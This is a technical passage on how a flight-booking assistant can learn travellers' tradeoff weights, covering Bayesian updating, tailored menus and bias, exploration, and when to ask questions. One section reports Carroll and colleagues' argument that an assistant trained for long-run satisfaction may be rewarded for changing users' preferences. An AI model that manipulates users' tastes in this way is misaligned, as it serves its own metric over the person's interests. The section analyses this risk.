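With 10,000 people, the five steps took about 12 hours, which is far too slow to repeat after every booking. The system runs them only periodically, perhaps overnight or once a week. Between runs, whenever someone makes a choice, it repeats steps 4 and 5 for that person alone and leaves the population averages and both spreads unchanged. This fast update takes from a few seconds to a few minutes and could run on a phone. It works as long as the population changes little between full estimations. A new client with no record gets the population's weights.

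### Results with simulated and real people

The first test used 10,000 simulated shoppers and eight menus. Each menu offered three bunches of grapes that differed in price, sweetness and crispness, plus the option of buying nothing. On average, sweetness was worth $1 and crispness $0.30. Both values had a standard deviation of $1 between people and $1 from menu to menu for the same person. The researchers ran the full estimation on the first three menus, applied the fast update to the next four, and predicted the eighth choice. They also simulated offering each shopper a single bunch to accept or decline.

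| What the system used | Average probability given to the actual choice | Shoppers accepting a single recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Population only | 0.397 | 62.5% |
| Three choices | 0.442 | 65.7% |
| Seven choices, the last four by fast update | 0.458 | 67.0% |
| Seven choices, full re-estimation | 0.458 | 67.0% |

The fast update did almost exactly as well as the 12-hour procedure. More than 70% of the gain from personal history came from the first three choices. The total gain was modest, probably because these shoppers' tastes varied as much from menu to menu as from one shopper to another, so knowing someone's average tastes perfectly would still leave half the variation unexplained. The shoppers followed exactly the model that the system assumes, so the test shows that the estimation works but provides little evidence about real people.

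Danaf and colleagues used the Swissmetro survey of choices between car, train and high-speed line to predict each traveller's ninth choice from the earlier ones. Using only population-level estimates, the average predicted probability of the actual choice was 0.509. It rose to 0.668 with two earlier choices from each person, 0.699 with five and 0.717 with eight. When they ran the full estimation on five choices and used the fast update for the other three, the average was 0.716.

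Personal history helped much more here than with the grapes, probably because weights varied much more between people than within one person's answers. A person one standard deviation above the average was estimated to put about 2.5 times as much weight on travel time as the average person, while the same person's weight varied by only about 2% from one menu to the next. But people answered all nine questions in one survey. Danaf and colleagues expect each person's weights to vary more between real trips, which are further apart and differ in context.

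When the system could recommend only one way to travel, it matched the person's ninth choice 77.0% of the time, against 60.9% for the version without personalisation. A cruder method, recommending whatever the person had chosen most often, matched it 76.3% of the time, so most of the benefit came from knowing the person's usual mode. A flight assistant has no exact equivalent of a usual mode, since the same flight rarely comes back at the same price and time, so weights may be more useful there.

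Danaf and colleagues also tried a bad population estimate. They set all the averages to zero and the spreads to an arbitrary standard value, then ran the fast update on all eight choices. The average probability fell from 0.717 to 0.630, which is lower than with two choices and a good population estimate. On the log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, eight choices with the bad estimate did better than two with the good one. On either measure, eight choices weren't enough to make up for the bad estimate.

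In both tests, the menus didn't depend on the estimates. This avoided endogeneity, the bias that can arise when an assistant's beliefs about a person determine which options they see.

### Differences between people and between trips

A model in which tastes vary across the population may predict a stranger's choices no better than one that treats everyone alike. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, explain this with two equally common types of people. One type chooses the first of two options 90% of the time and the other type 10% of the time. Both models give a stranger a 50% chance of choosing the first option. Once the person has chosen it, the model with varying tastes raises the chance that they will choose it again to 82%.

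Hess and van Cranenburgh found the same pattern in a dataset of real choices, with a median of 23 per person. The mixed logit, a standard model of varied tastes, fitted the data far better than a plain logit, but it gave a lower average probability to the choices new people actually made (0.739 against 0.778). It predicted better than the plain logit once the forecasts could use a person's own earlier choices, and its advantage grew with each one. This is encouraging for an assistant with returning clients, though the plain logit may be better for a client's first booking.

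They also show that the estimated spread between people can be too large. The model can account for similarity among one person's choices only by estimating larger differences in taste between people. If some travellers rebook the same airline out of habit, for example, that habit may appear in the model as strong taste. The shrinkage formula would then give too much weight to a few bookings.

It is less clear how much an assistant gains by modelling variation within a person. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) reports that most variation is between people. It says that adding within-person variation can further improve a model's fit, but cites 2021 work that found only a minor improvement over the standard mixed logit. Danaf and colleagues are more optimistic, citing a simulation in which models with both kinds of variation chose better menus.

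One reason for doubt is that the assistant doesn't know the weights for the next trip when it makes its recommendation. Knowing that they will vary makes the forecast more cautious but doesn't show which way they will go. Context can help predict the direction. In a 2019 doctoral thesis, *Online Discrete Choice Models: Applications in Smart Mobility*, Mazen Danaf added contextual variables to explain part of the variation between one person's choices. An assistant that knows a trip is for work could raise the value it places on an hour of the traveler's time before it ranks the flights, instead of treating an expensive booking as an unexplained deviation afterwards.

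### When tastes change for good

The fast update counts every past choice equally, however old it is. The periodic re-estimation picks up trends in the population, but if one traveller's tastes have shifted, the model represents the shift as high variation between that person's trips. Several statistical methods let the weights change over time.

The easiest is to discount old choices. Instead of multiplying the likelihoods together at full strength, the assistant raises each to a power that falls with age:

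P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) × Π P(choice | w)^(δ^age)

Here w stands for the weights and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and age is in years, a choice's influence halves every year. Suppose the traveller in the opening example booked flight A a year before the second flight. With equal starting beliefs, the average estimate after both bookings is $38 instead of $43, because the booking of flight A, which pointed to a high value of time, counts for half as much.

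Discounting also limits how much the assistant can learn about a person. Someone who books every three months never has more than the equivalent of about six new bookings on record, and if they stop travelling, the estimate of their weights gradually returns to the starting guess. A moving window discounts more abruptly, by dropping everything older than a cut-off.

Another method assumes that the weights follow a random walk, so the value of an hour, v, changes by a small random amount from one trip to the next. Before each booking, the assistant widens its uncertainty to allow for that change, then updates as usual. In the shrinkage example, if the assistant assumes fixed weights, one more trip after the first 36 moves the estimate by only 2% of the gap between it and the value that trip suggests. If v can change by about $5 per trip, each new trip moves the estimate by at least about 12%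 of that gap.

Suppose this traveller's value of an hour drops from $70 to $40 after the 36th trip. Ten trips later, the estimate with fixed weights is still about $22 too high on average, and the random-walk estimate is about $9 too high. But the random walk makes estimates noisier for people who haven't changed, with a typical error after 36 trips of about $10, compared with $6 without it.

These figures are again based on the simplifying assumption that a trip reveals its exact value of time. The particle filter is a common tool for real choices. It keeps a few hundred candidate sets of weights and changes each one slightly at random between trips. After a choice, it copies the candidates that fit the choice well and discards those that don't. Zhu (2020), in *Individual Preference Learning with Collaborative Learning Framework*, uses a particle filter in one system. In another, Zhu describes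 a person's weights as curves over time, each a mix of a few patterns of change that the whole population shares. When a person's record is short, other people's data can then help estimate the direction of change as well as the starting level.

Zhu tested this second approach on workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chose departure times for a series of hypothetical commutes. The approach predicted their choices better than the logit and mixed logit models did. A survey like this can pick up shifts that occur as people get used to the task, but not those that occur when someone changes jobs or has a child.

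Change-point detection is designed for such events. It assumes that tastes stay fixed for long stretches and occasionally jump. Suppose the assistant is sure, from a long record, that v is $100. It assumes a 5% chance of a jump before each booking, and that after a jump v is equally likely to be $20, $50 or $100. The traveller then books flight B over flight A. With a noise scale of $40, the chance of this choice is about 5% if there has been no jump and 39% if there has. Bayes' rule then gives a 30% probability that a jump has happened. If the traveller makes the same choice from the next such menu, the probability rises to 86%.

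An assistant using this method would largely discount one odd booking and start relearning after the second, which seems sensible. But it couldn't tell two holidays in a row from a change of taste without data on the purpose of each trip. The method also requires an assumption about how often people's tastes change. If the assumed chance of a jump were 1% instead of 5%, the assistant would need more bookings to reach the same confidence.

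### Starting well with a new traveller

Travel researchers have looked for good starting guesses for some time, because people may abandon an assistant whose first recommendations are poor. Campigotto, Rudloff and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations*, designed a system called FAVOUR for trips by car, by bicycle, by public transport and on foot. A new user first answers a few personal questions, and the answers place them in a group, such as students or retired people. The user then compares pairs of realistic routes, and the system keeps learning from the routes they take.

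FAVOUR builds its starting guess for a group from the group's earlier members. It estimates each member's weights as a bell curve, averages the centres of the curves, and sets the spread to cover both the differences between members and the uncertainty about each one. It then re-estimates every member from this shared starting guess and repeats the process until the result settles. This resembles hierarchical Bayes, with a quicker approximation in place of the long sampling. Unlike Danaf and colleagues' system, FAVOUR does not model random variation from trip to trip, but it captures part of that variation by using separate weights for each combination of transport mode and weather.

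Campigotto and colleagues tested the route-comparison stage on 40 people in Vienna. Each person ranked three routes in each of ten situations, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person. Some of the situations started or ended at the person's own home. The researchers built the starting guess from 39 people, treated as one group, and then predicted the fortieth person's choices.

The group's weights alone predicted 72.3% of comparisons correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Without them, the system needed more than ten of the person's own comparisons to exceed that accuracy. Starting from the group's weights improved accuracy by 10.6 percentage points after two comparisons and 4.3 points after ten, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after fifteen. It is a little surprising that fifteen comparisons were enough to make up for starting without the group's weights,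 since FAVOUR uses 59 weights, but many of them probably matter little to any one person.

A poor starting guess can be worse than starting with no information about other people. Campigotto and colleagues also simulated an earlier method by Theo Arentze, which differs from FAVOUR mainly in how it builds the starting guess. After two comparisons it was 9.8 points behind FAVOUR, slightly better than the version that started with no information. After fifteen it was still 5.6 points behind, while the no-information version had nearly caught up with FAVOUR. The original method might have done better than this reconstruction, but the result fits the Swissmetro test, in which eight choices didn't make up for a bad population estimate.

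### Adding language models

FAVOUR needs data from earlier users, which a new service doesn't have. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) get the starting guess from a language model instead. They describe the traveller to the model, for example as a commuter in a certain age and income range who pays their own fare, and ask what this person would pay to save an hour. A fixed formula converts the answer into weights for a logit model, and Bayes' rule then updates those weights. Asking for an amount of money makes sense because the scale of utility is arbitrary, while a language model's training text probably includes a good deal about what people pay for things.

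Arcanjo and colleagues tried the method on seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it predicted 62.5% of Swissmetro choices correctly. Hierarchical Bayes, fitted to about 1,100 other respondents and given the same personal details, got 70.3%. On records of real trips in London, the method got 61.9% and hierarchical Bayes got 78.3%. They also fitted hierarchical Bayes to surveys of increasing size, and it needed between about 6 and 40 respondents to match the quality of the language model's predicted probabilities. An assistant with a few dozen regular clients would therefore probably do better to learn from them than to rely on the language model's guess.

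The language model was also far too sure of itself. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range around each amount, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from choices, so they set the uncertainty themselves. They also gave the same model a person's past choices and asked it to predict the next one directly. This was never significantly better than updating the explicit weights, and it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. The model, Qwen3-32B, is fairly small, so a stronger one might do better at direct prediction. (Other researchers train language models to imitate the Bayesian update itself, as with the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested.)

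*Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. In its system, ATHENA, the model proposes utility formulas for each demographic group and revises them based on how well they fit. The model then writes a description of how each individual decides and refines it using that person's data. On a sample of 500 Swissmetro travellers, ATHENA predicted 81.3% of choices correctly, against 61.0% for a standard logit model. The group formula alone reached 65.7% and the personal text alone 60.4%, so the higher accuracy required both.

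These results come from single runs with two records per traveller, which is very little data for learning an individual's tastes. ATHENA's probabilities were also poor, and clearly worse than the logit model's. Its cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 1.09, compared with 0.84 for the logit model and 1.10 for giving each of the three modes a one-third chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that cautious probabilities may suit uncertain human decisions, but an assistant needs good probabilities to decide whether to book a flight or ask first.

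*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights and uses the language model mainly to interpret what people say. The system stores 200 candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. When the person chooses between two options, the system updates these probabilities using the logit rule. When the person writes a remark, the language model scores what it implies about each weight, and the system converts the scores into a limited update of the same probabilities. A booking and a remark such as "I hate long layovers" can therefore both count as evidence about the same weight.

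GUIDE also stores rules separately from the weights. In a weighted sum, a low enough fare can make up for an overnight flight. A traveller who won't fly overnight at any price can instead state this as a hard rule, and the system removes those flights. A soft rule only lowers an option's score. Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on simulated investors choosing portfolios. It made better early recommendations than the methods they compared it with, but combining different kinds of evidence made it less stable later in the conversation. The free-text update seems the most fragile part for real travellers, because how much it changes the weights depends on how a language model interprets one sentence.

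Text can also make the stored weights easier to check. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to find the dimensions on which people's choices differ and to describe both ends of each in plain language, such as caring more about plot than character arcs. The aim is to let people read and edit what the model has inferred. A traveller might read "You usually pay about $45 to save an hour" and correct it to $30 after moving to a job that doesn't pay for their flights, rather than wait for the model to learn this from several new bookings.

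## Simulations of an assistant that chooses what to show and what to ask

In the tests with grapes and with the Swissmetro survey, the researchers fixed the menus without looking at anyone's tastes. A working assistant chooses the options itself, and it chooses those that fit its estimate of the traveller's tastes. When the traveller books one of them, the booking seems to confirm the estimate.

Suppose a traveller values an hour at $60. The assistant assigns a 10% chance to $60 and a 90% chance to $20, so its average estimate is $24. It shows the traveller three of the four available flights.

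| Flight | Price | Hours | Full cost at $24 an hour | Full cost at $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | $210 | 8 | $402 | $690 |
| F | $225 | 8 | $417 | $705 |
| G | $240 | 8 | $432 | $720 |
| H | $340 | 5 | $460 | $640 |

At $24 an hour, H ranks last, so the traveller sees only E, F and G and books E, even though H would have suited them best. If the same thing happens on ten trips, an assistant that stores only purchases will have a record of ten cheap, slow flights and good reason to infer that the traveller cares more about low fares than about saving time.

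An assistant that also stores the menus will not make this mistake. E, F and G all take 8 hours, so the value of an hour adds the same amount to each and cancels out of the logit formula. E therefore has the same probability whatever an hour is worth, and Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at $24. But the estimate would still be $24 after a hundred such trips, because someone who sees only slow flights cannot show that they would pay for speed.

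The traveller could break the loop by rejecting all three flights or finding H on another site. Many people probably won't, since the point of having an assistant is to avoid searching.

### Why tailored menus can bias an estimate

Endogeneity is a correlation between the variables in a model and its unobserved error. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) explain in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* how it arises when a system adapts its menus. Hierarchical Bayes and similar models assume that a person's deviation from the population average is unrelated to the options the person sees. A recommender breaks this assumption when it shows fast flights to people who seem to like speed. Adaptive surveys usually create the opposite correlation. After a respondent chooses an option, they make that option worse to see whether the respondent will switch.

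Earlier studies disagreed about whether this spoils the estimates. Danaf and colleagues show that the answer depends on which data the analyst keeps. Let X₀, X₁ and so on be the menus, d₀, d₁ and so on the choices, and θ the unknown weights. The probability of a person's whole record is

P(d₀ | X₀, θ) × Q(X₁ | d₀, X₀) × P(d₁ | X₁, θ) × …

Q is the rule that produces each new menu. It uses the choices people made, not their true weights θ, so given those choices, Q does not depend on θ. It multiplies the probability by the same constant whatever the weights are, so the analyst can drop it. The ordinary calculation then gives consistent estimates, which approach the true weights as the sample grows. This requires that the first menus did not depend on people's tastes and that the analysis includes every menu that influenced a later one.

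If the first choices are missing, the analyst has to average Q over everything the person might have chosen. The probability of each possibility depends on θ, so Q is no longer a constant. For example, a menu full of fast flights is evidence that the traveller used to book fast flights, and the ordinary calculation ignores this evidence.

Danaf and colleagues measured the damage by simulating 10,000 people who chose among monthly transport plans. The plans differed in price, access to public transit, access to shared bikes and the number of taxi-style trips. For each of 16 menus, the system showed three of ten available plans, and people could decline all three. The first two menus were random. After that, the system showed the three plans that ranked highest on its current estimate of the person's weights.

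| Menus in the analysis | Average value of transit access | Average value of bike sharing | Average value of having any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| 1 to 3 | $96 | $49 | −$50 |
| 1 to 16 | $99 | $50 | −$51 |
| 3 only | $191 | $91 | $99 |
| 3 to 5 | $118 | $59 | −$15 |
| 3 to 16 | $100 | $50 | −$42 |

With the full record, the estimates were close to the true values after three menus, even though the third was tailored. Without the two random menus in the data, the estimated value of transit access was almost twice the true value. By the third menu, the people who saw plans with transit were mostly those who had already shown that they liked it, but the analysis treated them as a random sample. The error shrank with more menus because later menus depend increasingly on choices that are in the data. The last column was still inaccurate after fourteen tailored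 menus.

The estimates of how much people differ were even less accurate. The true standard deviation in the value of having any plan was $100, but the estimate from the third menu alone was about $714. An assistant that relied on this estimate would give too much weight to each client's first few bookings.

The direction of the error also depends on how the system builds its menus. In a second simulation, each menu contained the three plans most similar to the person's last choice. Dropping the first two menus again made the estimated value of transit too high, but this time it made the estimated value of having any plan too low. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimates without knowing the rule the system used to build the menus.

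These results are a problem for assistants that discard old bookings to keep up with changing tastes, because a moving window removes the early menus needed to interpret the rest of the record. Danaf and colleagues suggest estimating the population's preferences from a subset of users with complete histories, then updating the estimates for each individual. The problem is harder for an assistant that imports a new client's bookings from another website, because that site probably tailored its menus too and is unlikely to share its records of them.

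The simulated people followed the assumed model exactly and their tastes never changed. The simulation also assumes that the pool of available options is independent of taste, which is often false in practice. For example, a system can't offer car trips to someone without a driving licence, and whether a person has a licence partly reflects how much they like driving. Consistency is also a large-sample property and doesn't help a traveller who only ever sees E, F and G.

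### Exposure bias in choices by real people

In recommender systems, a related problem is called exposure bias. Past recommendations influence what people choose, and those choices then train the next recommendations. Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, tested it in a controlled online study where each participant made 40 choices, each from a menu of four educational courses. The researchers divided 100 courses into two halves and picked five target courses from the second half. From the participants' choices, they built pairs of datasets that differed only in how the second half had appeared. In one comparison, the target courses appeared 3.2 times as often as they should have. In the other, they appeared beside either popular or unpopular courses.

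The researchers trained recommenders on some participants' choices and looked at how the rankings changed for other participants. Conventional recommenders, which record what a person picked and treat a sample of everything else as unwanted, ranked the over-exposed courses up to 17 places too high out of 50. Weak or strong rivals shifted a course's ranking by 8 to 10 places. Two methods designed to remove exposure bias cut the effect of over-exposure by about a third, but no such method that the researchers could fairly assess noticeably changed the effect of rivals.

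Discrete choice models, such as the logit, showed almost no bias from over-exposure or unequal competition when they accounted for the whole menu. A simpler version that scores each course without considering the others handled over-exposure but not unequal competition. This is another reason for a flight assistant to store menus as well as purchases.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to travel, since Krause and colleagues chose the rate of over-exposure arbitrarily. They also measured how some people's menus distort recommendations for other people. In a personal assistant, this distortion could mainly affect the starting guess about a client, which the assistant bases on other clients.

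Krause and colleagues found no significant differences among the choice models that use the whole menu, though they note that their dataset may have been too small to reveal any. In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) find on synthetic data that the form of the model does matter. They compare the logit with the exponomial model, which assumes a differently shaped error distribution. In their example, both models give a good option an 88.1% chance of being chosen over a poor one. When a middling option joins the menu, both give it a 24.5% chance. The logit takes this share from the other two options in proportion to their original shares, leaving the poor option with 9.0%. The exponomial model takes more from the poor option, leaving it with 5.3%.

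An assistant that assumes the wrong pattern will misread choices from larger menus, and in these experiments the wrong model also made the recommender more vulnerable to exposure bias. To avoid this, Krause and Oosterhuis estimate the shape of the error from the data along with people's tastes. Their method worked whichever model had generated the choices, but it still assumes that the errors for different options are independent. This is often false for flights, because someone with an unrecorded dislike of an airline will avoid all of its flights.

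### Showing an option in order to learn

The assistant in the opening example could replace flight G with H. This would be exploration, which means choosing a menu partly for what the answer will reveal. Exploitation, its opposite, means showing whatever looks best given what the assistant already knows.

With a noise scale of $40, a traveller who values an hour at $60 would book H from the new menu 67% of the time, and one who values it at $20 would book it 9% of the time. If the traveller books H, the assistant's average estimate rises from $24 to $38, and a second such booking would raise it to about $54. If the traveller books E or F, the estimate falls to between $21 and $22.

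To get this information, the assistant has to take G off the menu. Some $20-an-hour travellers would have had a good reason to book G that the model doesn't include, such as its departure time. If the noise in the logit rule is treated as reasons of this kind, losing G costs such a traveller about $6 on average, while gaining H is worth about $35 to a $60-an-hour traveller. Given the assistant's beliefs, the swap loses about $2 on this trip. It gains about $2 on average on each later trip, because the assistant will know whether to keep showing fast flights, so it breaks even after one more trip and comes out ahead after that. The swap may not be worth making for a client who travels once every few years.

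These averages don't show that nine times out of ten, the traveller does value an hour at $20 and gets a worse menu, one meant for someone else. Exploration can also drive people away. Song (2018), in *Personalization of Future Urban Mobility*, notes that someone who dislikes most of the options in a travel app will probably leave and becomes less likely to open it again. Adding a fourth slot for H would avoid most of the loss but make the list slightly longer.

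Song treats the choice of menus as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. One family of solutions adds a bonus to options whose appeal is uncertain, so that they appear more often until the system has more data on them. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a set of weights at random from the system's current probability distribution and builds the menu as if those weights were correct. In the opening example, it would design one menu in ten for a $60-an-hour traveller, and that menu would include H. As evidence about the traveller's tastes accumulated, such menus would become either rare or normal, depending on whether it supported the $60 figure.

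Danaf and colleagues' argument for consistency also applies to random menus of this sort, because the probability of each menu still depends only on the record.

It is less clear how much deliberate exploration a travel assistant needs. Song combined a bandit method with hierarchical Bayes estimates. In simulations, the combination beat ordinary personalised menus in a fairly specific case, when conditions were disturbed and people's tastes also varied from trip to trip. Fares and schedules change constantly, so even an assistant that never explores will show a range of tradeoffs by accident. In Danaf and colleagues' simulation, two random menus and a changing pool of plans were enough for good estimates of the population's tastes. People whose tastes are far from the starting guess are the most likely to need exploration, because the assistant would otherwise seldom show them what they want.

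### Recommendations that change the traveller

So far, the menus have affected what the assistant can learn but not what the traveller wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that it is unsafe to assume people's preferences are fixed, because they change and a system that interacts with people can be one of the causes. Designers who make this assumption and train a system to keep users satisfied over a long period may reward it for making users easier to satisfy.

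Suppose a traveller starts out valuing an hour at $20, and a year of menus that list fast, expensive flights first raises this to $60. They now book H and are pleased with it. H is $50 better than E at $60 an hour, but $70 worse at their original $20. The user model may be accurate both before and after the change, so better estimation can't determine whether the assistant has served the person well.

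Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem by letting a person's reward function change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. They then compare eight definitions of acting in the person's interest. The definitions differ in which of the person's preferences count, such as their initial preferences, their preferences at each moment, or their final ones. Every definition either permits influence that people would probably object to or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

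One response is to shorten the assistant's horizon so that it tries only to make the current booking go well. It then has no incentive to shape the traveller's tastes for next year. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy. The assistant may still influence tastes over the long run by accident, and it would also stop planning ahead in ways the traveller would welcome. Exploration, for instance, is worthwhile only if the assistant is also meant to improve later trips.

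One could also object that much influence is harmless or welcome. A traveller who tries a night train on the assistant's suggestion and comes to love night trains has changed, but few people would call this manipulation. An assistant that avoided all influence could never suggest anything new. This objection seems right, but the designer must still decide which changes count as discovery and which as manipulation, and the bookings look the same in either case.

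The argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much any assistant has changed anyone's tastes. For flights the effect may well be small, since people see prices and travel times in many other places. But the argument does make Danaf and colleagues' analysis less reassuring, because that analysis assumes stable preferences and extends to changing ones only if the model represents the change explicitly.

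### Deciding which questions are worth asking

An assistant can also ask. A direct question gets round the problem of unseen options, but it takes the traveller's time and may require them to disclose something private. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study which questions are worth this cost for an assistant that serves the same person over many tasks. They define the value of asking about a missing preference m, after task t and with T tasks in all, as

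value(m) = E[ΔU(task t+1; m) + … + ΔU(task T; m)] − cost(m)

ΔU is how much better the assistant would do on a task if it knew m. The burden of asking combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosure. It occurs once, while the benefit recurs whenever the preference matters.

The obvious alternative, asking only when the answer would improve the current task by more than the penalty for asking, can rule out questions that are worthwhile over several tasks. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a question about seats has a penalty of 0.15 and improves each flight booking by 0.05. Asking gives a net loss of 0.10 on any one booking, so an assistant following this rule will never ask, however often the person flies. Over four bookings, the improvement totals 0.20, which is more than the penalty for asking once.

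The formula also works for tradeoff weights. In the opening example, there is a 10% chance that knowing how much the traveller values an hour would improve the menu by about $35, so the answer is worth about $3.50 a trip. If the traveller would give up $10 to avoid the question, it is not worth asking for one trip and is barely worth asking for three. This assumes that the traveller answers accurately and that their tastes don't change.

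Wang and colleagues' method estimates the value of a question by running the assistant on sample tasks with and without the answer. It multiplies the average improvement on each type of task by the expected number of such tasks, adds up the results and subtracts the burden of asking. It then asks the question with the most net value per unit of burden, recalculates after each answer, and stops when no question is worth asking or when it reaches a limit for that interaction.

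They tested the method on 180 synthetic users with 27 attributes each, about half of them hidden from the assistant at the start. The tasks covered travel, dining, shopping, scheduling and work events. Some hidden attributes affected many tasks, and others, such as a favourite colour, affected none. The program that played the user gave exact answers but refused the most sensitive questions. These were the results over ten tasks, each worth at most one point:

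| Way of deciding what to ask | Questions asked | Utility before costs | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Ask what a language model thinks most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.080 | 5.631 |
| Count only the benefit to the current task | 2.0 | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| Count the benefit to future tasks | 3.7 | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Know the answers and the future in advance | 2.1 | 7.265 | 7.058 |

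Asking about everything produced good recommendations but scored worse overall than asking nothing. The two would have tied if the effort of answering questions had counted about a third as much. The gap also depended on the number of tasks. Among users with at least one preference that was worth asking about only because the answer could be reused, asking everything was 1.3 points behind asking nothing after ten tasks and 0.3 behind after twenty. Relying on the language model's own judgment of importance worked poorly however effort was weighted, because it led to questions about every hidden attribute that had no effect on any task.

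Over twenty tasks, Wang and colleagues counted 576 missing preferences that were valuable enough to justify a question and easy enough to ask about. For 198 of them (34.4%), no single task justified the question, but reusing the answer across tasks did. The rule based only on the current task acquired 5.1% of these 198 preferences, and the new method acquired 80.3%.

The methods differed much less in usefulness than in those percentages. Over ten tasks, the new method led the current-task rule by 0.09 points, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Over twenty tasks, among the 120 users who had such preferences, the lead was 0.26 points and significant. The planner that was given the answers and future tasks in advance acquired only 44.9% of the 198 preferences and still did better than either method, so the new method was probably asking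 too many questions.

The all-knowing planner never needed to ask about one of these preferences before the first task that used it, so the benefit did not come from asking early. An assistant can therefore wait until the traveller's first flight to ask about seats, as long as it takes later flights into account when deciding whether to ask. The results barely changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions about each user's future tasks with the assumption that all types of task were equally likely. Better forecasts might help elsewhere, because the model, Qwen3-8B, is small and the tasks were fairly regular.

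Real people give vague answers, change their minds and get annoyed in ways that a fixed penalty per question doesn't represent. The calculation also assumes that the assistant will use its stored answers, which language models often fail to do.

### Drawing out what people leave unsaid

Wang and colleagues' assistant chose its questions from a complete list of attributes and received unambiguous answers. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a less orderly task. GPT-4o plays a traveller who asks for help with a trip involving some mix of flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, but doesn't mention their preferences. The traveller hints at one when the assistant asks about the right subject, or unprompted if the conversation goes several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tightly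 packed schedule.

The benchmark has 471 test scenarios with a limit of 20 turns each. An option scores 0.8 if it satisfies every preference, 1 if it is also the best value, and 0 otherwise. In the main test, the assistant could recommend only one option for each part of the trip. In a variant it could recommend several, and only the best of them counted. These are the results for the three highest-scoring models:

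| Model | Score with one option | Preferences revealed | Score with several options | Preferences revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27% | 0.710 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 30% | 0.673 | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34% | 0.612 | 42% |

With one option, none of the eleven models tested drew out more than about 26% of the preferences by asking. Travellers volunteered the rest of what the models learned. At best, about a third of a model's messages to the traveller touched on a real preference. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

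The benchmark treats each preference as a condition that an option meets or fails, so it doesn't test whether an assistant can find out how strong a preference is.

Learning more about the traveller didn't reliably lead to better recommendations either. GPT-4o scored highest in the test with several options, even though it uncovered the fewest preferences of any model there, presumably because it offered enough options for one to fit. Offering many options this way may serve the traveller well on a single trip.

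## Experiments on how stable people's tradeoffs are

Simulated travellers have fixed tastes because a programmer set them, but an assistant can't assume that a human client does. In the usual economic account, each person has a set of tradeoff weights and sometimes departs from it by mistake, as the logit choice rule describes. Many psychologists think instead that people work out what they want when they have to answer, using whatever the question and the menu bring to mind. If preferences are constructed this way, there may be no single value of an hour, v, for the assistant to find.

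The two accounts predict different kinds of inconsistency. If people have stable weights but make mistakes when applying them, those mistakes should not depend on how the question is phrased. But if people construct their preferences, irrelevant details should push many people's answers in the same direction.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed people pairs of bets and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play, then showed them every bet alone and asked them to put a price on it. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth just under $4 on average. Someone with a stable ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

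Many people did the opposite. The percentages below are shares of the cases in which people had chosen that bet.

| How people priced the bets | People analysed | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price, imaginary money | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying price, imaginary money | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling price, real winnings | 14 | 56% | 11% |

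Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could explain these results. They assumed that choices and prices both come from one true ranking, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet. Let a and d be the shares of cases where choice and price agreed, on the safer bet and on the long shot, and let b and c be the shares where they disagreed. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

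p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The three experiments gave estimates of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270 for p(1 − p), which can't be more than 0.25, so no error rates fit. Sampling error could push an estimate slightly over the limit, so the nearest possible case, p = 0.5, was also tested. In that case the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, which was clearly rejected in all three experiments.

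People seem to have used different weights when choosing between bets and when pricing them. In the second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, the difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not their prices. The ratio of possible winnings predicted which bet they priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03). Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little, while a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

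In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, yet priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone who saw only the choices or only the prices would conclude that the student has stable preferences and makes few errors. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

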